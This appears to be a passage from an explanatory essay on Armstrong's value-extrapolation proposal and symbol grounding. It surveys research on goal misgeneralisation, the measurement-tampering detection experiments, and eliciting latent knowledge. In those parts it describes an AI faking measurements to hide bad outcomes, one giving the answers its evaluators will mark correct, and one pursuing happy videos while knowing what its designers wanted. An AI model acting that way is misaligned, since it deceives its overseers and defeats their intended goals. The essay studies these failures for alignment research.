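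The prudent agent comes closest to Armstrong's argument, since nobody told it which goal was correct and it still got more coins. But it had only two candidate goals, so the experiment doesn't test Wentworth's objection. It used a plain average instead of a logarithmic mix. The agent also explored levels where the coin was visibly not at the end. The equivalent for the happy-videos AI would be to observe many situations in which the videos and the humans' happiness diverge, before it had the power to cause them.

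### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE trains two classifiers on the same labelled data, finds the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on only those examples. The user has to set a lower bound on the mix rate.

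One test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 84.7% on the birds and 63.1% on the backgrounds. With the bound set at 0.5, ACE's two classifiers scored 92.8% on the birds and 90.7% on the backgrounds. With the bound at 0.1, the background score was 74.0%. In separate tests, ACE did poorly when the true mix rate was below the bound.

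Their most relevant experiment concerned measurement tampering. The labelled examples came from situations in which measurements were always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" always agreed. In the unlabelled examples, an agent might have faked the measurements to hide a bad outcome. Choosing between these two interpretations of the labels is close to choosing between R1 and R2. On one of two tasks, ACE separated real successes from fake ones almost as well as the best specialised method. On the other, it clearly beat the simpler baselines, though the specialised method did best.

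This supports Armstrong's premise more than CoinRun does, because the wrong candidate is a form of wireheading. But here too, ACE relied on outside information. Daniels and colleagues knew that the agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so they could specify which kind of disagreement ACE should look for and which classifier would be the honest one. They also acknowledged that two classifiers can learn to disagree about unrelated features. In that case, R1 might not be either of the AI's two candidates.

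Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved the least encouraging result for the premise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including about things its evaluators can't observe. The AI might instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct, which resembles R2. They proved that if training doesn't favor one agent over another that is equally capable, it may produce an AI that does this even when the evaluators never make a mistake during training.

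The theorem shows only that this can happen, and it concerns a process that ends with a single agent, so it might not apply to an AI that keeps both candidates. A companion theorem is harder to avoid. It shows that if the evaluators' mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluators. Suppose some of the videos labelled happy show miserable actors with convincing smiles. "Make videos that look happy" still fits every label, but R1 doesn't. An AI that keeps only perfectly fitting candidates would drop R1, so Armstrong's proposal needs some tolerance for error. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes symbol grounding easier for the AI.

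Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) have a more hopeful theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They imagine a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the corner. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a mouse that just runs to the corner does almost perfectly on average, so standard training may not correct it. In their alternative, an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets mazes with the cheese far from the corner until it learns to go to the cheese. They proved that ideal training of this kind avoids goal misgeneralisation. In experiments, existing versions were more robust than standard training, though not perfect.

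The proof assumes that the designers can train the agent in situations where the goals diverge, and can score it reliably there. They would have to score the happy-videos AI correctly in a world full of happy videos and unhappy people. Designers who could do this would have much less need for value extrapolation. The proof's training method is useful when situations where the goals diverge are rare in training, but in Armstrong's problem they are missing from training altogether.

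Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent pursues when its training is compatible with more than one. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, using over 100 training sequences, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of pairs, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Shape usually affected choices more than colour did, and goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage that no longer rewarded them.

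Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in a different maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So the feature an agent pursues seems to vary with the set-up, even if it is predictable within a given set-up. This makes counting hypotheses a poor guide to R1's weight, which weakens Wentworth's objection. But it is little reassurance, because the features that stand out to a network need not be the ones people care about, and a video feed is much more conspicuous to an AI than a person's state of mind.

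The best recent support for Armstrong's "strong belief" comes from robotics. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and may learn only to pack paintbrushes. They gave a language model the person's demonstrations and examples of other behaviour, and asked what intent explained the difference. From an answer such as "pack art supplies", the model could infer that modelling clay should be treated like the paintbrush and a dish scrubber should not. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method worked better than matching objects by appearance or by similarity of name.

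Here a system with broad knowledge of the world found the intended goal from a few ambiguous examples, as Armstrong predicted. But the researchers had described the robot's situation to the model in words, and none of the tasks let the robot succeed by tampering with its own records.

One reader of Aligned AI's CoinRun announcement argued that an AI able to do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence equally well and then look for a way to tell them apart. The reader thought it would do the same with hypotheses about its goal, and that an AI that couldn't would be too limited to be very dangerous. This makes it likely that an advanced AI would at least think of R1, but it might not act on it. Amin and colleagues built their robot to act on whatever intent the language model inferred, whereas an AI that had already settled on R2 could infer just as accurately that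 its designers wanted happy humans and still go on making videos.

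## Whether the argument grounds a symbol or avoids the problem

Worley's objection to the January 2022 post was one sentence long. It did not deny that the AI might end up making people happy. It said that Armstrong had shown grounding to be a "non-problem for the purposes of value alignment", which is different from solving it. Whether that is right depends on which of these results the argument delivers:

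- The symbol for the AI's goal refers to happy humans.
- Happy humans are one of several things the symbol might refer to, and the AI keeps all of them in play.
- Things turn out well for humans although nothing settles what the symbol refers to.

Armstrong assumes only that happy humans are among the goal's possible referents, and concludes that things turn out well. He doesn't claim that the goal ends up referring to happy humans.

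An AI can produce a good outcome without settling what a symbol refers to, but neither definition counts that as grounding. Suppose a note says "meet me at the bank" and its reader can't tell whether that means the riverside or the building. Sending a friend to each place ensures that the meeting happens, but the reader understands the note no better. The classical definition requires that understanding. Armstrong's requires that an observer could use the symbol as evidence for its referent, and the AI's total score, log(R1) + log(R2), is poor evidence of happiness. Doubling R2 raises the score by log(2), just as doubling R1 does, so an observer who sees only the score can't tell whether anyone is happier.

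The argument comes closer to grounding a symbol when the candidates are taken separately. Suppose the AI's estimate of R1 rises when people become happier and doesn't change when someone copies a video. The estimate is then good evidence of happiness, and Armstrong would call it well grounded. He always asks whether a symbol is well grounded *to a particular referent*, since two people may use one word for different things. The classical definition is harder to meet, but an AI that can tell happy people from recordings of them has at least some of the understanding that definition requires.

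The argument does involve a grounded symbol, but it is R1 rather than the AI's overall goal. Worley is right that the goal can stay ambiguous, but grounding is still a problem for R1. If the AI's version of R1 referred to smiling faces, the conservative mix would produce smiling faces and videos without necessarily making anyone happy.

### Whether the argument is circular

R1 can only become a candidate if the AI already represents humans and happiness. Armstrong expected it to become one because a good world model would include humans who are sometimes happy. A critic could reply that an AI with such a model has done most of the grounding before value extrapolation begins. Armstrong's own objection to coherent extrapolated volition, that it needs symbol grounding and so can't help to solve it, seems to apply to R1 too.

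The best defence of Armstrong's claim is that an AI can have grounded concepts but an ungrounded goal. Even a perfect model of the world doesn't determine which part of it the designers meant to pick out with their videos. If Armstrong's claim is about what the goal refers to, given such a model, it isn't circular. It is narrower than "solving symbol grounding" suggests, though he did qualify it with "at least in part".

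His Linear A example supports this reading, since the short bilingual key helps only a reader who already has grounded symbols. The happy videos could work as a similar key. The designers would point at examples and the AI would match them to a concept it already has, so nobody would have to define "happy".

Armstrong also described how relations between symbols can narrow down their meanings. Suppose an agent's word "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and its word "snark" probably means fur. If the agent thinks snark is nearly certain wherever there is gavagai, then gavagai is probably a rabbit. If it thinks snark is very unlikely there, gavagai is probably a meal. One commenter thought that a large enough body of Linear A text would need no key, since it describes a world that its readers share.

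Some experimental evidence supports this. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that AI systems trained separately on text and on images arrange their concepts in similar ways. In one experiment, an agent had to match two new words with two new images, using only their similarities to words and images it could already pair. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another, researchers matched a vision model to a language model without any known pairs, and the resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

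A few examples can therefore settle the meaning of many other symbols. But these experiments can't separate R1 from R2. Matching the word "dog" to pictures of dogs doesn't determine whether "dog" means dogs or pictures of dogs, because every example fits both meanings. Some ambiguities of this kind are harmless. Armstrong was content to treat "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as the same meaning, since an observer would make the same predictions with either. But a powerful AI could produce videos of happy humans without making any humans happy. Pointing to examples can replace a definition only if the examples, or something else the AI knows, cover the cases where the possible meanings differ.

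### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

An AI could also understand R1 perfectly and have no interest in it, like the meteorologist on her day off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites a stock phrase for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care", in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025).

Armstrong's argument rules this out by design, because each candidate is a reward function, not just a concept, and the conservative mix gives every candidate a share of the AI's effort. But developers don't build today's language models with an explicit list of candidate rewards, so any step from representing a concept to pursuing it as a goal has to come from training.

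Carlsmith thinks training makes that step more likely. Language models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" early, and those concepts can then shape the models' motives. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have aimed human motives directly at "inclusive genetic fitness" (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) because humans had no such concept until recently.

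One reader doubted that learning a concept early makes much difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which the reader estimated would take about 20,000 years to read non-stop. With that much training, the reader argued, a model could learn an easy idea first and still drop it for a harder one that predicts slightly better. Armstrong concedes that R2 fits the videos best, so an AI might likewise learn R1, happy humans, first and later replace it with R2, the videos.

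Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that human data makes human concepts more salient to AIs, but add that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, rather than all of Shakespeare, which is astronomically more likely but still hopeless. The comparison explains their view but gives little support for it, because it works only if the target stays tiny even for an AI that already has the right concepts.

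Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to go rogue than rely on AIs sharing human goals. He thinks AIs could do this reliably enough even with somewhat alien motives. He accepts that an enormously powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would create a world of roughly no value to humans, except when those goals put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right".

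Armstrong's conservative mix could fall under this exception, since it gives R1 weight without requiring the AI to choose R1 over the other candidates. But the mix doesn't relax the standard of grounding for R1, which would still have to be exactly right.

### Whether language models have grounded symbols

If the argument takes its grounding from the AI's world model, it matters whether current AIs have grounded world models. Armstrong suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, might be grounded only "as text". It would know that people who write "snow" also tend to write "cold", but it might not know how actual snow relates to temperature, or how the weather affects what people write. He thought it might still understand the connections between the words better than any human does.

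In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to connect words with the scenes they describe. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of speech to and by children, which include notes on what is happening. Each word had two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in the notes and "book" in speech began as different symbols for the model.

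Wu and colleagues then tested 100 common nouns. In one example, the notes mention a child asking for a new book. The child then says "I love this", and the model has to predict the next word. They measured the model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the spoken word "book", and compared this with its surprisal when the notes mention a toy instead.

The matching note made the spoken word easier to predict in Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Early in training, the effect was strongest for words whose two codes often appeared near each other. That relationship later weakened while the effect kept growing, so co-occurrence can't fully explain it. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the middle layers, specifically to certain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Disabling these heads raised average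 surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76.

Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used photographs instead of notes, and almost none in LSTMs, an older type of network. This is good evidence that models learn to link words to a representation of a scene and use that link, but weaker evidence that the words refer to the world. They acknowledge that one can view the text experiment as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect to each other. The photographs go beyond text, but a link between the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse fits an R1-like and an R2-like reading equally well.

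The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a more general case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in February 2026. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

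Language models can meet the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote their training text. People rely on similarly indirect information when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. Models can meet the condition about selection through fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards qualities such as factual accuracy. If a state inside the model survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its function is to track the facts.

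Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither a body nor images to refer, and that having them isn't enough. In their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they write that a model that takes in images needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space". By their account, the goal of the AI trained on happy videos would refer to happy humans only if training had selected the goal for tracking human happiness, and the videos alone would not have distinguished tracking happiness from tracking happy videos.

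*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes their conclusion using the same kind of theory. It argues that initial training makes a model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects it towards what people *believe*, as expressed in their texts and annotations. That would be closer to R2 than to R1, since people can believe that a video shows a happy person and be wrong. But the paper adds that a system can understand something even if its internal states are not directed at the world.

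Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent symbol grounding by using text that humans have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A well-informed person consults reliable sources, and a model produces an output that its user interprets. The model is sound on a given question if

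P_AI ⊆ P_human,

meaning that every claim in its answer is also one that the person could have drawn from the sources. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy. Only humans also have a direct link of experience to the world, and Floridi and colleagues hold that images don't supply one, because an image file is just another representation.

They assume the missing link as part of their framework rather than deriving it. This assumption is also very demanding. They think even robots with sensors fall short, because robots process representations of sensor data instead of experiencing the world. By that standard, Harnad's own remedy of sensory copies and learned categories might not be enough if an engineer built it with a camera.

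Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models don't refer as humans do, but may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited through language. Researchers have not reached a consensus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

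Armstrong's empirical definition makes much of this dispute irrelevant to his claim. Grounding inherited from human writing is good enough for him if an observer can rely on it across a wide range of environments. But inheritance may limit that range, because human writing covers situations that humans have met or imagined, and value extrapolation has to work in situations that an AI creates and nobody has described.

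### Armstrong's prediction about GPT models

In the Linear A post of 2020, Armstrong wrote that the symbols of the GPT models were "almost certainly ungrounded", and he suspected that these models would level off at or near the best human ability. He reasoned that a model can predict human text well using a simplified picture of how people write, so it would not need to learn the deeper facts about the world that produce the writing.

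Armstrong proposed testing whether GPT-3, or a successor, could come up with relativity if given all the physics papers up to 1904. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did. One reader thought that enough text would give a model human-level grounding, and that the real obstacle was extrapolating to new ideas. Another replied that in Armstrong's view extrapolation requires grounding. For example, a student who has memorised the formulas of calculus without understanding them can't prove new theorems.

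AI has since proved many new theorems. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or humans relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

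AI has not levelled off near human ability in mathematics, but this doesn't show that the models' symbols are grounded. A proof-checker accepts or rejects each step by its form alone, so a program could in principle excel at proofs checked this way even if none of its symbols referred to anything outside mathematics. Armstrong may have been wrong about either the models being ungrounded or ungrounded models levelling off.

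He had also allowed that some pressures, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, could push a model beyond its simplified picture of human writing. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, so today's models differ somewhat from the ones his argument was about. But it only pushes a model towards whatever the reward measures. In mathematics, a proof that passes the proof-checker is almost always correct. A reward for making humans happy, however, has to rely on something like a video, a facial expression or a survey answer, and an AI can produce any of those without making anyone happy.
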